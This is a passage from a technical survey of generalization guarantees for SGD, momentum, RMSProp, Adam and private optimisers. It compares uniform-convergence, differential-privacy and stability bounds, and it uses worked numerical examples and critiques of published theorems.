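Their theorem covers many passes if the steps shrink faster. For step sizes proportional to t^(−3/4), the rate is the same and the stopping time is of order (n/p)², which in the example is 400 million steps, or 400 passes. The theorem shows that a long run with small steps can do as well as a short run with larger ones, but it does not show a gain from reusing the data. Lei (2023), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Optimization with Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Problems*, uses algorithmic stability instead and obtains a rate of n^(−1/6), which does not depend on p and equals 0.1 for a million samples.

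*High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* states the stopping rule in terms of U, so it applies to any decreasing schedule. With step sizes 1/t, U grows only like log T, and reaching √(n/p) = 141 would take about 10⁶¹ steps. Cosine decay, a common schedule in deep learning, lowers the step size from h₀ to zero along half a cosine wave. This makes U about h₀T/2, but for fixed h₀ the sum of the squared step sizes also grows in proportion to T, which makes the bound grow too. Choosing h₀ = 1/√T avoids this and gives a stopping time of about 4n/p, or 80,000 steps.

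The case for stopping early is weaker when the gradients do not grow with the radius, as with the logistic classifier with squared loss, because raising T from one pass to a thousand then barely changes the 2016 gap bound.

Lei and Tang trained this classifier for 200 passes on each of three small data sets with step sizes 5/√t, holding out 20% of the data for testing and averaging over 100 repetitions. The training gradient kept shrinking and the difference between the training and test gradients kept growing, as the theory predicts. But the test gradient stayed level until the end, so there was no sign that stopping after one pass would have helped. They also compared constant step sizes with step sizes proportional to 1/√t and 1/t, tuning the initial step size for each, and 1/√t gave the smallest test gradients.

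If the training loss satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition for every training set, SGD with step sizes proportional to 1/t no longer converges too slowly. The iterates move only about √(log T) from the start, and after n steps the excess risk is of order p/n, up to logarithmic factors.

### Noise with heavier tails

The standard guarantee bounds an expected value. Markov's inequality converts it into a bound that holds for a single run with probability 1 − δ, but multiplies the bound by 1/δ, which is 100 for 99% confidence. Madden and colleagues point out that this is acceptable if one can train several times and keep the best result. For a single run, a factor of log(1/δ), about 4.6 at the same confidence, would be better, but proving such a bound requires an assumption about how often the gradient noise is very large.

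Measurements suggest that the noise is not always close to normal. Madden and colleagues cite tests by Panigrahi and colleagues, who found normal noise when each step averaged 4,096 samples but not when it averaged 32. With 256 samples, the noise started out normal and stopped being so during training. A common way to allow heavier tails is the sub-Weibull condition, which requires

E exp((‖eₜ‖/K)^(1/ω)) ≤ 2

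for some scale K. The exponent ω is 1/2 for sub-Gaussian noise and 1 for sub-exponential noise. The condition limits the probability that the noise exceeds 10K to 2e⁻¹⁰⁰ for ω = 1/2, to 0.00009 for ω = 1 and to 0.085 for ω = 2.

In 2022, Li and Liu, in *High Probability Guarantees for Nonconvex Stochastic Gradient Descent with Heavy Tails*, bounded the training and population gradients together for SGD with sub-Weibull noise and step sizes proportional to 1/√t. *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* goes further and allows noise whose logarithm is normally distributed, which is not sub-Weibull for any ω. For step sizes proportional to 1/√t, the average squared population gradient norm is again of order √(p/n), but with an additional factor of

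exp(2 (log(T/δ))^(1/β))

where β > 1 and smaller values of β allow heavier tails. This factor grows more slowly than any power of T, but it is not small. For β = 2, δ = 0.01 and 20,000 steps, it is about 2,000. With a million samples and 50 parameters, the bound on the squared norm is then about 14 when K and the other constants are one. Lowering it to 0.01 would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ samples.

### Clipping

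Gradient clipping limits the damage from rare, very large gradients. Whenever gₜ is longer than a threshold c, the optimiser shortens it to length c. Li and Liu (2023), in *High Probability Analysis for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization with Clipping*, assume only that the q-th moment E‖gₜ‖^q has a fixed bound for some q between 1 and 2, so the variance may be infinite if q is below 2. With the moment bound set to one, clipping has two effects:

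- It biases the gradient by at most c^(1−q), because only gradients longer than c change.
- It limits the variance to c^(2−q), because no clipped gradient is longer than c.

Up to constants, the average squared training gradient is then at most

1/(hT) + h·c^(2−q) + c^(2−2q)

Setting c = T^(1/(3q−2)) and h = T^(−q/(3q−2)) makes all three terms equal and gives the rate T^(−(2q−2)/(3q−2)). Li and Liu prove that this rate, which is optimal, holds with high probability. To bound the population gradient, they add the uniform gap and control the distance travelled much as Lei and Tang do. The average squared norm of the population gradient is of order √(p/n) for every q, because the two errors still balance at U = √(n/p). Heavier tails only increase the number of steps needed to reach that total. The table gives this number for a million samples and 50 parameters, with constants set to one.

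| Finite moment q | Squared training gradient after T steps | Steps before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(−0.5) | 20,000 |
| 1.5 | T^(−0.4) | 240,000 |
| 1.2 | T^(−0.25) | 400 million |

SGD on stored data draws from a finite list of gradients, so their variance is always finite, but it may grow with n. Suppose the probability that a per-sample gradient is longer than s falls like s^(−1.5), which makes the population variance infinite. The longest of a million gradients then has length about 10,000, the variance over the sample is about 100, and both grow with n. Moments of order below 1.5 stay bounded, so a condition on such a moment can hold with the same constant at every sample size.

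The gap bound does not cover such gradients, however, because it contains G₀, the largest possible per-sample gradient at the starting point, which would be infinite in this example. *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* also requires G₀ to be finite. Together with smoothness, a finite G₀ bounds every per-sample gradient within a given ball. These papers therefore relax the noise assumption for the optimisation error, but features with power-law tails remain as much of an obstacle to the uniform bound as in 2016. *Stability and Generalization of Nonconvex Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) instead uses algorithmic stability, for noise with a finite moment of order between 1 and 2.

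### Momentum

With momentum, each step combines the new gradient with a fraction γ (often 0.9) of the previous step. Li and Liu's 2023 paper covers clipped SGD with momentum and clipped methods with adaptive step sizes. In *High Probability Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization with Momentum* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues prove what seem to be the first bounds on the population gradient for ordinary momentum without clipping, assuming sub-Weibull noise. Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition they bound the excess risk instead, and the rate reaches order 1/n² if the minimum risk is small and the per-sample gradients satisfy an additional condition.

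For Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current one, Li, Tang and Liu give a bound without the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. The average squared population gradient norm is of order √(p/n), up to logarithms, after about n/p steps with step sizes hₜ proportional to 1/√t. They assume bounded variance instead of the stronger sub-Weibull condition, but they also need Lei and Tang's bound on √hₜ times the gradient norms, which already limits the noise at step t to a constant divided by √hₜ.

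The rate in n and p is the same as for plain SGD, but the constants are much worse. For M = 1 and γ = 0.9, the theorem allows a first step size of at most about 0.00003, whereas the SGD analysis of Lei and Tang allows 0.5. Momentum makes the steps effectively about ten times longer, since each gradient contributes to many later steps, but they are still about 1,500 times shorter than those allowed for plain SGD. The bound on the training gradient grows as the steps get shorter, so the theorem does not explain why practitioners find momentum useful.

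## RMSProp and Adam

Momentum changes the direction of each SGD step. RMSProp and Adam also rescale the step separately for every parameter. The bounds on the gradient gap still apply, because they hold at every θ in a ball, but showing that the training gradient becomes small requires new proofs.

### The two updates

For each parameter, RMSProp keeps a running average vₜ of its squared gradients and divides the gradient gₜ by the square root of that average:

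vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − h gₜ/(√vₜ + ν)

All operations apply to each coordinate separately. The number β₂ determines how slowly the average forgets old gradients, and the stabilising constant ν prevents division by zero. Adam replaces gₜ in the second line with a running average of gradients, and it corrects both averages for having started at zero:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − h m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ν), where m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ)

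A common choice for β₁ is 0.9. Dereich and Jentzen (2026), in *Convergence Rates for the RMSprop Optimizer with Full Control of the Hyperparameters*, list the PyTorch defaults as ν = 10⁻⁸, with β₂ = 0.99 for RMSProp and β₂ = 0.999 for Adam.

Suppose one coordinate of the gradient is always 1 and another is always 0.001. Adam moves both parameters by about h per step, whereas SGD moves the first a thousand times as far as the second.

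To bound the population gradient where Adam stops, we need the same three things as for SGD: a proof that the training gradient becomes small, a ball that contains the iterates, and a uniform bound over that ball on the gap between the training and population gradients. If Adam and SGD stop in the same ball with equally small training gradients, the uniform bound gives both the same guarantee, so it cannot explain why one does better on new data.

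### How far Adam can travel

SGD takes long steps when the gradients are large, which is why it took some work to bound its path. Adam's steps have a maximum length. The average vₜ contains (1 − β₂)β₂ᵏ times the squared gradient from k steps earlier, so if β₁ < √β₂, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|mₜ|/√vₜ ≤ (1 − β₁)/√((1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂))

in every coordinate. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 the right-hand side is 7.3, and the corrections for starting at zero only lower the ratio. No parameter therefore moves by more than 7.3h in one step, however large the gradients are. For RMSProp, β₁ is zero and the limit is 1/√(1 − β₂), or 10 at the default setting.

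With h = 0.001 and 1,000 parameters, Adam is at most 230,000 from its starting point after a million steps. This estimate is crude, but the 2016 gap bound depends directly on the radius only through a logarithm. For τ = 1 and a failure probability of 1%, raising the radius from 10 to 230,000 multiplies that bound by at most 1.6. The estimate is therefore good enough for the logistic classifier with squared loss, whose gradients do not grow with the weights.

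If the gradients grow in proportion to the radius, as smoothness alone allows, the gap bound becomes tens of thousands of times larger, which makes the estimate useless. Lei and Tang's argument that SGD's distance grows only like the square root of the total step size does not carry over directly to RMSProp and Adam, because it relies on noise that averages to zero. These methods divide by √vₜ, which depends on the same noise, so the noise no longer averages to zero after the division.

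### Steps in the wrong direction

The same division can make Adam move the wrong way on average, because it shrinks rare large gradients more than frequent small ones. Reddi, Kale and Kumar showed in 2018 that for any fixed β₁ < √β₂ there is a convex problem on which Adam does not converge to the minimum.

An example of this kind exists for the default settings. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, and let the loss on one sample be 1,000,000θ with probability two in a million and −θ otherwise. The average slope is about 2 − 1 = 1, so the minimum is at θ = −1. Almost all gradients equal −1, and each of them raises θ by about h. When a gradient of a million arrives, Adam lowers θ by only about 32h in total, and the inflated average vₜ then keeps θ almost still for about 20,000 steps. These large gradients are 500,000 steps apart on average, so θ has time to rise by about 480,000h before the next one.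 Adam therefore spends nearly all its time near θ = 1, where the average loss is highest.

In a fixed problem, a β₂ closer to 1 reduces the error but does not remove it. Take the loss (θ − z)²/2, where z is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so that the minimum is at the mean, θ = 1. With β₂ = 0, RMSProp uses only the sign of each gradient and ends at the median, θ = 0, where the population gradient is −1. With β₂ close to 1 and small steps, it settles where the population gradient is approximately

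((1 − β₂)/2) · E[g³]/E[g²]

Here g is the gradient on one sample. In the example this is −4(1 − β₂), or −0.04 for β₂ = 0.99 and −0.004 for β₂ = 0.999. With a million samples, the gap between the training and population gradients is about 0.003. At Adam's default β₂ of 0.999, the optimiser's error is about as large as this sampling error, and longer training does not reduce either.

### Conditions for convergence

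One way to guarantee convergence is to make ν large. Zhou and colleagues do this in their analysis of private training. For RMSProp on the training loss, with smoothness constant M and per-sample gradients no longer than G, they require h ≤ ν/(2M) and

1 − β₂ ≤ ν²/(16G²)

For G = 1 and β₂ = 0.99, ν must be at least 0.4. At the default ν = 10⁻⁸, β₂ would have to be within 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of 1. For Adam with β₁ = 0.9, the step size must be at most about 0.05ν/M. These conditions keep the effective step h/(√vₜ + ν) within the range safe for ordinary gradient descent, but they introduce a constant that grows like 1/ν. The analysis therefore shows that rescaling the steps does limited harm, but it doesn't show that rescaling helps.

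Dereich and Jentzen prove a bound for RMSProp whose constants do not depend on β₂, as long as it is at least 1/2, or on ν, which may even be zero. If a bound grew like 1/ν², the default setting would multiply it by 10¹⁶. They bound the expected excess loss after n steps, counting only runs that have stayed in a given region. It is at most the sum of three terms:

- a term that shrinks exponentially with the total step size,
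- a constant times the current step size,
- a constant times (1 − β₂)².

The last term matches the example above, where the gradient error is proportional to 1 − β₂ and the excess risk to its square. The result requires the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition and bounded per-sample gradients within the region. Each coordinate of the per-sample gradient must also be nonzero often enough, which for β₂ = 0.999 means that the probability of it being exactly zero must be below 99.7%. This rules out regions containing a point where the model fits every sample exactly, because all the gradients are zero there. The constants contain a factor of 8,192p, so the bound is informative only for very small steps and β₂ very close to 1.

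### Rates in the ℓ₁ norm

Li and Lin (2024), in *On the O(√d/T^{1/4}) Convergence Rate of RMSProp and Its Momentum Extension*, need neither bounded gradients nor the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. They assume that the loss is smooth and that the noise in each coordinate of the gradient has bounded variance. Write σₛ² for the sum of these variances and, as before, Δ for the initial excess loss. Up to logarithmic factors and a term that falls faster with T, the average ℓ₁ norm of the gradient over T steps is at most

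√p (σₛ²MΔ)^(1/4) / T^(1/4)

The SGD rate is the same expression without √p, but it bounds the ordinary (ℓ₂) norm. The two norms satisfy ‖x‖₂ ≤ ‖x‖₁ ≤ √p‖x‖₂, so what the result means for the ℓ₂ norm depends on how evenly the gradient is spread over its entries:

- If a few entries dominate, the norms are almost equal and the guarantee is √p times weaker than for SGD. RMSProp would need p² times as many steps to make up for it, or a million times as many for p = 1,000.
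- If the entries are independent normal variables with the same variance, the ℓ₁ norm is about 0.8√p times the ℓ₂ norm. The factor √p cancels and the guarantee matches the one for SGD up to a constant.

Li and Lin trained a 101-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100 and found that the ratio of the norms stayed of order √p throughout training. This measurement supports the second case for that network but is not part of the proof.

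Their settings differ from common practice. They use β₂ = 1 − 1/T, which is 0.999999 for a million steps, and start v₀ at a fraction of the noise variance instead of zero. The step size is c/√(pT) for a constant c. Under these settings each parameter moves by at most c/√p per step, so the whole vector moves by at most c per step and stays within cT of its starting point.

This supplies what was missing for a bound on new data. The 2016 theorem applies if its noise scale τ holds over a ball of radius cT, and a radius that large adds only a multiple of log T to the theorem's constant. With 1,000 parameters, a million samples, a million steps and all constants set to one, the ℓ₂ norm of the training gradient is at most about 0.04 if the gradient's entries are evenly spread and 1.0 in the worst case. Adding the gap of 0.12 between the training and population gradients gives population bounds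 of about 0.16 and 1.1.

### Privacy as a way to reuse data

Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid the uniform gap with differential privacy. Write S and S′ for two data sets that differ in a single sample. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set Y of possible outputs,

P(A(S) ∈ Y) ≤ e^ε P(A(S′) ∈ Y) + δ

Here ε measures privacy, not gradient tolerance. For ε = 0.1 and negligible δ, replacing one person's data can make any outcome at most 1.11 times as likely.

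To make gradient descent private, Zhou and colleagues add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the empirical gradient. Replacing one sample changes that gradient by at most 2G/n, and the noise has to hide this change at each of the T steps. Up to a constant, this requires

σ² = G²T log(1/δ)/(n²ε²)

Private RMSProp and Adam replace gₜ with the noisy gradient, here without Adam's bias corrections. The noise inflates vₜ by about σ² in every coordinate, which can make the steps tiny, so Zhou and colleagues cap vₜ at a constant λ. With the cap, step length is no longer bounded.

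Privacy limits the gradient gap because a private algorithm cannot depend much on any one sample. The reasoning is as follows:

1. Take one training sample zᵢ and evaluate one coordinate of its gradient at θₜ.
2. Imagine a second run in which a fresh sample replaces zᵢ. The new θₜ is independent of zᵢ, so the expected value of this coordinate equals that of the population gradient.
3. By privacy, θₜ has nearly the same distribution in both runs. The expected values in steps 1 and 2 therefore differ by at most 2G(e^ε − 1 + δ), which is about 2Gε when ε and δ are small.
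4. The same holds for every sample, and therefore for their average, the empirical gradient.

With G = 1 and ε = 0.01, the difference in each coordinate is about 0.02, no matter how many passes the algorithm has made over the data. This argument bounds only expected values, so Zhou and colleagues use a stronger theorem that Dwork and colleagues published in 2015. Under that theorem, the difference in a coordinate exceeds s only with small probability if ε ≤ s/13, δ is small enough and n ≥ 2 log(8/δ)/ε².

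### Checking the claimed rate

Zhou and colleagues apply the theorem with s = σ, so that the sampling error in each coordinate is no larger than the added noise. Their Theorem 2 then bounds the distance between the noisy gradient and the population gradient by about √p σ at every step. For private gradient descent, the average squared norm of the population gradient is at most of order

MΔ/T + pσ²

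With G, M, Δ and the logarithms set to one, they choose T = nε/√p. Then σ² = 1/(nε√p), and both terms equal √p/(nε). For a fixed ε, the gradient norm is of order p^(1/4)/√n, compared with √(p/n) from uniform convergence. With 1,000 parameters, a million samples and ε = 1, the claimed bound is 0.0056 and √(p/n) is 0.032.

But Theorem 2 requires ε ≤ σ/13. In this example σ is 0.00018, so ε = 1 is about 70,000 times too large. Theorem 3, which states the rate, allows any positive ε, and its proof uses the conclusion of Theorem 2 without checking this condition. Substituting σ = (nε√p)^(−1/2) into the condition gives

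ε ≤ 0.18 (n√p)^(−1/3)

which is 0.00057 in the example. At this ε, gradient descent takes only 18 steps. Inserting the largest allowed ε into √p/(nε) and taking the square root gives a gradient norm of order

(p/n)^(1/3)

This is 0.1 in the example, or 0.24 with the factor 13 included. It is larger than √(p/n) whenever p is smaller than n, so the method does not improve on uniform convergence. Changing the number of steps T does not help, because the best T gives the same order. The theorem also requires n ≥ 2 log(8/δ)/ε². For ε = 0.00057 and δ = 0.001, that is about 55 million samples, so the theorem does not cover the example.

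Arora and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2022. They point out that the bound omits a term of order √p ε, the sampling error from all p coordinates together. With this term included, no choice of ε gives a better rate than (p/n)^(1/3). The omission affects the population bounds for all three private optimisers, because their proofs all use Theorem 2.

The bounds on the training gradient still hold, because their proofs use only the size of the added noise and not the condition on ε. For private gradient descent, RMSProp and Adam, the norm of the training gradient is of order p^(1/4)/√(nε), up to logarithms. For RMSProp and Adam, this also requires the conditions on ν. Adding the uniform gap gives a bound on the population gradient. With ε = 1, the sum is about 0.0056 + 0.032, so the gap dominates and the rate is again √(p/n). Wang and Xu had already obtained this rate for private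 gradient descent in 2019.

### Experiments with private optimisers

Zhou and colleagues also compared the three methods on two image data sets, using small batches of samples. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with ε between 0.31 and 1.34, and the larger network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ε between 1.39 and 25.12. They averaged results over five runs of 100 epochs (passes through the data) each. Private RMSProp and Adam reached higher training and test accuracy than private SGD on both data sets. On MNIST they also progressed faster, especially at the smallest ε, whereas on CIFAR-10 their advantage grew with ε. The title of *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) fits the MNIST result better than the CIFAR-10 one.

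These experiments do not test the theorems, because they measure accuracy rather than gradients and use ReLU networks, which are not smooth. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so the condition in Theorem 2 would require an ε about 4,000 times smaller than the smallest used on CIFAR-10. At the largest, ε = 25.12, the factor e^ε is about 80 billion, so the privacy guarantee is almost meaningless.

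The comparison may also favour the adaptive methods. Zhou and colleagues clipped CIFAR-10 gradients to length 0.1 and tried only the step sizes 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, so an SGD step was at most 0.01 long, apart from the added noise. RMSProp and Adam divide by the typical size of the gradient, so clipping limits their steps much less.

### Adding noise without a privacy requirement

In the same year, Zhou, Karimi and colleagues, in *Towards Better Generalization of Adaptive Gradient Methods*, used the idea purely to improve results on new data. They note that Adam and RMSProp often do worse than SGD on new data when the network has more parameters than samples. Their method, Stable Adaptive Gradient Descent (SAGD), is RMSProp with noise added to the gradient. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution.

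This analysis does enforce the condition ε ≤ σ/13, by limiting the number of steps. With σ = n^(−1/3), the squared norm of the population gradient is at most of order p/n^(2/3) at the best iterate, up to logarithms. The norm itself is therefore of order √p/n^(1/3), although the introduction gives n^(−2/3) for the norm. With 1,000 parameters and a million samples, √p/n^(1/3) is 0.32, ten times √(p/n). The allowed number of steps is

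T = n^(2/3)/(169 G₁² (log p + (7/3) log n))

where G₁ bounds the ℓ₁ norm of a per-sample gradient. For G₁ = 1 this is 1.5 steps, so the theorem says almost nothing about training at this scale. The proof also assumes that the noisy gradients are bounded, which Laplace noise does not satisfy.

A second version uses less of the privacy budget. It splits the data in half and computes a gradient on each half. If the gradients differ by more than a random threshold, it uses the first half's gradient with added noise. Otherwise, it uses the second half's gradient without noise. The privacy loss grows only with the number of disagreements, so the method can take more steps if these are rare. The worst-case rate is the same as before.

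In experiments with small batches, SAGD compared well with SGD with momentum, Adam, RMSProp and AdaBound, a method that moves gradually from Adam to SGD. Zhou, Karimi and colleagues measured perplexity on the Penn Treebank text corpus, where a lower score means better prediction of the next word. With a two-layer recurrent network, SAGD reached a test perplexity of 60.7, and the next best method, RMSProp, reached 62.9. With three layers, SAGD reached 59.4 and the next best method, AdaBound, reached 62.3. Adam and RMSProp began to overfit after 150 to 200 epochs, but SAGD did not. On CIFAR-10, SAGD had the highest test accuracy with ResNet-18 and about the same accuracy as SGD with VGG-19.

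In NeurIPS's public reviews of *Towards Better Generalization of Adaptive Gradient Methods* (2020), one reviewer found the accuracy of the competing methods on CIFAR-10 lower than usual for these networks and blamed short training runs of 100 epochs. Another asked for a comparison with plain SGD plus normal noise, because such noise may help for reasons unrelated to privacy. NeurIPS's meta-review (2020) recommended acceptance, along with longer runs and a baseline of SGD with private gradients. The published version reports 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 but does not include that baseline, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the noise and how much from its combination with RMSProp.

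### Later private rates

Arora and colleagues avoid the sampling gap with their one-pass private version of SPIDER. Hiding one sample's influence on SPIDER's small gradient differences takes less noise than hiding its influence on a full gradient. In ordinary SPIDER, however, each estimate would contain the noise from every earlier update in its phase. Their version arranges the updates in a binary tree of depth D, so that a phase of 2ᴰ steps adds at most D noisy updates to any estimate, or at most 10 for 1,024 steps.

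The table compares the rates for 1,000 parameters and a million samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The privacy parameter is 1, except in the third and fourth rows, whose analyses require it to be below 0.01.

| Analysis | Order of the population gradient norm | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Private gradient descent plus uniform gap | p^(1/4)/√(nε) + √(p/n) | 0.037 |
| Zhou and colleagues, as claimed | p^(1/4)/√(nε) | 0.0056 |
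| Zhou and colleagues, with the condition on ε | (p/n)^(1/3) | 0.1 |
| Zhou, Karimi and colleagues | √p/n^(1/3) | 0.32 |
| Arora and colleagues, one pass | n^(−1/3) + p^(1/4)/√(nε) | 0.016 |

If only the training gradient needs to be small, a private method that reuses the data reaches order (√p/(nε))^(2/3), which is 0.001 in this example. For smooth convex losses, Arora and colleagues show that the best possible population rate, up to logarithmic factors, is 1/√n + √p/(nε), also about 0.001.

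Guarantees for private methods that also avoid saddles are less settled. Ganesh and colleagues claimed in 2023 to find approximate second-order stationary points of the population risk at the rate n^(−1/3) + (√p/(nε))^(3/7). Liu and Talwar (2024) report in *Adaptive Batch Size for Privately Finding Second-Order Stationary Points* that a later analysis found a problem in the saddle-escape step, which weakens the guarantee.

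For losses that depend on θ only through a linear predictor, Arora and colleagues return to uniform convergence. They use a random matrix to compress the feature vectors into fewer dimensions, train privately there, and map the result back to the original parameters. To pass from the training gradient to the population gradient, they prove a new gap bound of order 1/√n that grows only logarithmically with the radius, whereas the 2018 bound grows in proportion to it. The resulting population gradient norm is of order

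1/√n + min((√k/(nε))^(2/3), (nε)^(−2/5))

where k is the number of linearly independent feature vectors in the data. With a million samples, ε = 1 and k = 1,000, this is about 0.002. If k is very large, the second option in the minimum takes over and the bound is about 0.005, regardless of the number of parameters.

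## Bounding the gap only where the algorithm ends

A uniform bound covers every θ in a ball, although training returns only one of them. Differential privacy removed the need for a uniform bound by limiting how much one sample can influence the result, but it required added noise. Algorithmic stability applies the same idea to algorithms without that noise. If the output barely depends on any one sample, each training sample behaves almost like a fresh one, so the gradient gap at the output is small.

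### Stability in gradients

Two training sets S and S′ are neighbours if they differ in a single sample. Write A(S) for the parameters that an algorithm returns on S. Lei calls the algorithm uniformly stable in gradients with parameter β if, for all neighbours S and S′ and every sample z,

E‖∇ℓ(A(S); z) − ∇ℓ(A(S′); z)‖² ≤ β²

The expectation is over the algorithm's random choices, which are the same in both runs. In the constant-prediction example, training returns the average ȳ. If every y is 1 or −1, changing one of 100 samples moves ȳ by at most 0.02 and the gradient 2(θ − y) by at most 0.04, so β = 0.04.

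Lei proves that for any algorithm with this property and any differentiable loss,

E‖∇R(A(S)) − ∇R̂(A(S))‖ ≤ 4β + √(v/n)

where v is the variance of the per-sample gradient at the output, summed over its entries and averaged over training sets. If 1 and −1 are equally likely in the example, v = 4 and the bound is 0.16 + 0.2 = 0.36, while the actual expected gap is about 0.16.

A similar bound for loss values is older and has no 1/√n term. It limits the average of the signed gap, in which positive and negative errors cancel. Lengths of vectors cannot cancel in this way. In the example, the difference between the two gradients averages exactly zero over training sets, although it is almost never zero on any one of them. Lei's proof therefore needs extra steps:

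1. Let Sᵢ be the training set S with a fresh sample in place of zᵢ. For each i, replace A(S) with A(Sᵢ), both in the population gradient and in the gradient on zᵢ. By stability, each replacement costs at most β on average, so the two together cost at most 2β.
2. Let ξᵢ be the remaining difference between the population gradient and the gradient on zᵢ, both at A(Sᵢ), averaged over the fresh sample. Since A(Sᵢ) does not depend on zᵢ, the mean of ξᵢ over zᵢ is zero. Its variance is at most v.
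3. If the ξᵢ were independent, their average would have a typical length of at most √(v/n). They are dependent, because A(Sᵢ) still depends on the other n − 1 samples.
4. The dependence is weak. Replacing another sample zⱼ changes ξᵢ by at most about 2β. Because ξⱼ has mean zero over zⱼ, we can subtract from ξᵢ a version of it that does not depend on zⱼ without changing the expected inner product of ξᵢ and ξⱼ. Doing the same for ξⱼ shows that this inner product is at most 4β².
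5. Across all pairs, the dependence adds at most 4β² to the mean squared length of the average, and hence at most 2β to its length.

The bound has no separate factor for the number of parameters p, because the proof doesn't cover the parameter space with a grid. But v can grow with p. If every entry of the per-sample gradient has variance 1, then v = p and the second term is √(p/n), which is unavoidable even at a fixed θ. If the gradients have bounded norm, the second term is of order 1/√n. This was the case in the earlier example with a separate bump for each region of parameter space, where the uniform gap was √p times larger.

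### The stability of SGD

Suppose SGD takes T steps, each on a sample drawn at random from the n stored ones. It draws any particular sample with probability at most T/n. If it never draws the sample on which S and S′ differ, both runs return the same θ. If it does draw that sample, Lei assumes only that the per-sample gradients at the output have a root-mean-square norm of at most G, so they differ by at most 2G. This gives β ≤ 2G√(T/n), and the expected gap is at most

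8G√(T/n) + G/√n

The argument does not use the step size or the shape of the loss, so it also covers Adam and needs no bound on how far the iterates travel. It fails for full-batch gradient descent and for variance-reduced methods such as SVRG, which periodically compute the gradient on the whole training set, because every sample then affects every run.

The bound quickly becomes useless as T grows. If no gradient is longer than 1, the gap cannot exceed 2, and 8√(T/n) reaches 2 at T = n/16, or 6% of one pass. SGD's training gradient shrinks only like T^(−1/4), so the two errors balance when T is of order n^(2/3), where both are of order n^(−1/6). For a million samples with constants set to one, they balance at 10,000 steps, where each error is 0.1. With the constants from Lei's proof, and with G, the smoothness constant M and the starting loss all equal to one, the bound on the sum of the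 two errors is smallest at about 310 steps, where it is 0.42.

Ten thousand draws from a million samples contain only about 50 repeated pairs. If SGD reads 10,000 fresh samples instead, its optimisation error is still 0.1 and there is no gap to add. A full pass over the million samples lowers this error to 0.032. Lei acknowledges that single-pass SGD has the better guarantee, and leaves open how to improve the stability analysis of nonconvex SGD when T > n.

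Lei obtains nearly the same rate for AdaGrad-Norm, which sets its own step size. It adds up the squared norms of all gradients so far and divides each step by the square root of the total:

bₜ² = bₜ₋₁² + ‖gₜ‖²,  θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − h gₜ/bₜ

Unlike RMSProp, it uses one divisor for all parameters and does not discount old gradients. The steps shrink automatically, so the user does not need to know the noise level in advance. With T of order n^(2/3), the population gradient norm is of order n^(−1/6)√(log n). The factor √(log n) is about 3.7 for a million samples.

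The rate improves under the strong growth condition, which requires the average squared per-sample gradient to be at most a constant times ‖∇R̂(θ)‖². Under this condition, wherever the training gradient is zero, the gradient on every sample is also zero, as happens when a model fits all its data. SGD can then use a constant step size, and about √n steps give a population gradient norm of order n^(−1/4). For a million samples, that is about 1,000 steps and a bound of 0.032, ignoring constants.

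### Smaller steps

The argument above uses a worst-case bound as soon as SGD draws the sample that differs. With small enough steps, the two runs stay close even after that. Suppose they are a distance d apart and both take a step of size h on the same sample. If the loss is smooth with constant M, the gradients differ by at most Md, so the new distance is at most (1 + Mh)d. This growth compounds over steps, so with M = 1, ten thousand steps of size 0.01 can multiply the distance by up to about 10⁴³.

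Steps of size c/t avoid this explosion. Hardt, Recht and Singer proved in 2016 that the gap in loss values is then of order T^(Mc/(Mc+1))/n for bounded, smooth, nonconvex losses with bounded slopes. With Mc = 1 and a million samples, this expression is 0.01 after 100 passes, long after the T/n argument has become useless.

The drawback is slow optimisation, because the step sizes add up to only c log T, or about 19 after 100 passes with c = 1. Lei gives 1/log T as the order of the training gradient norm, but the standard argument gives that order for the squared norm. The norm is therefore of order 1/√(log T), or about 0.23, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 10⁴³ steps.

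This choice is unnecessary when the loss is convex. A gradient step of size at most 2/M on a smooth convex loss never moves two points further apart. Two SGD runs on datasets that differ in one sample therefore move apart only when SGD draws that sample, which happens with probability 1/n per step and adds at most 2Gh to the distance. After 100 passes over a million samples with h = 1/√T and G = 1, the expected distance between the runs is at most 0.02. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (Lei, Wang and Yuan, 2026) extends the convex analysis to momentum. The stability bound worsens by a factor of order (1 − γ)^(−3/2), about 32 for γ = 0.9, but the excess risk still reaches the optimal order 1/√n.

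### When stability gives the smaller bound

Uniform convergence allows any number of steps T as long as the iterates stay in the ball, but its gap grows with the number of parameters p. The stability gap grows with T but not with p. The table adds the optimisation error T^(−1/4) to each gap for a million samples, with all constants set to one.

| Steps T | Fresh samples, no gap | Stability | Uniform, p = 50 | Uniform, p = 1,000 | Uniform, p = 10,000 |
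|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 1 million | 0.032 | 1.0 | 0.058 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 100 million | not available | 10 | 0.036 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

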